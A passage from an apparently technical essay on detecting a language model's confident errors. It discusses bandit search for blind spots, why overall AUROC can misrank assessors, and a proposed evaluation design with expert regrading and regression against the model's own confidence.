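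In the worked example, a 20% budget would let a person check 140 of the 700 confident answers. Random checks would find about 12 of the 60 errors. Someone who knew the bad group in advance would find about 43, by reading all 100 answers in it and 40 others. The bandit should find a number between those two, since it has to use some labels to find the group.

Those tests favoured the method. Lakkaraju and colleagues created the blind spots by removing particular groups from the training data, so the errors were likely to cluster. The exception was the Amazon reviews test, where classifiers trained on electronics reviews had to judge book reviews. The 65% threshold also includes many cases that few people would call confident. With a language model, the choice of groups would matter even more. Grouping questions by subject would put the hydrochloric acid question among other chemistry questions,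 most of which the model may answer correctly, while grouping them by prompt style might isolate the failure.

The search can find only errors already in its pool. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg and colleagues instead paid people to submit cases. People can use what they know about the world to think of cases nobody has collected, but they get no help in deciding where to look. People could find the first example of a new kind of failure, and the bandit could then search for more.

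Adding every error from such a hunt to an assessor's record would distort its probabilities. In the example, adding another 100 confident errors to the 700 confident answers would raise the apparent error rate from 8.6% to 20%. It would be better to use these errors to identify suspicious kinds of question, and then grade a random sample of each kind to measure how often the model actually fails.

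### A test restricted to confident answers

None of these studies scores a trained assessor on high-confidence errors alone. Lakkaraju and colleagues come closest, because their search covers only confident predictions. However, it selects cases for a person to label and doesn't predict the model's success on new questions. Xiao and colleagues' generalized correctness model also learns from past results, but they graded it on all answers together.

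An overall score can rank two assessors in the wrong order. Suppose one assessor merely reproduces the model's own division into confident and doubtful answers, while a second flags only the group of 100 questions that contains 42 confident errors and gives all other questions the same score. The counts in the worked example determine both AUROCs.

| Assessor | AUROC, all 1,000 answers | AUROC, the 700 confident answers |
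|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the model's confidence | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Flags the one bad group | 0.57 | 0.80 |

By its overall score, the second assessor looks nearly useless. But it is the only one that reveals any confident errors.

For a direct test, researchers would first choose a confidence signal and a threshold on separate data, before seeing the results, so that they couldn't pick the threshold that makes the assessor look best. They would then keep only the answers above the threshold. In the worked example, 140 of the 200 errors are doubtful ones, so an assessor trained on all the answers may mostly learn to predict those. The test should therefore compare it with an assessor trained only on confident answers, which would have fewer errors to learn from, all of them confident.

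Experts would next check every apparent confident error and a random sample of the confident answers marked right, without seeing the assessor's predictions. This check matters more for an assessor than for most other methods, because an assessor can learn to predict grading errors. If most of a model's recorded failures come from faulty questions or answer keys, as with GPT-5.6-Sol's repeated physics failures, an assessor trained on the original marks could score well by recognising badly written questions. The experts should therefore correct the training record as well as the test set.

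The evaluation should also include separate results for new questions of familiar kinds, to show whether the assessor can detect known blind spots, and for whole subjects or prompt styles missing from the record, to show whether it can predict new ones.

The last step is to measure what the assessor adds to the model's own signal. Let c be the model's confidence that its answer is right and a the assessor's predicted chance of success. One can fit

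log-odds(right) = β₀ + β₁ · log-odds(c) + β₂ · log-odds(a)

on one set of confident answers and compare its predictions on another set with those of the same formula without a. If a doesn't improve them, the assessor has only rediscovered what the confidence signal already shows. The comparison should also include other self-assessments, such as the effort and ability ratings that Bhattacharyya and colleagues collected, and a plain table of the model's past accuracy by subject. An elaborate assessor that can't beat such a table isn't worth building.

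For practical use, the most informative result would be the share of confident errors that a person finds by reading a fixed share of the answers, such as the 10% that the assessor ranks as most suspicious. Measuring this to within about 7 percentage points would require 200 confident errors. At the rate in the worked example, finding that many means grading about 3,300 answers beyond those used for training.
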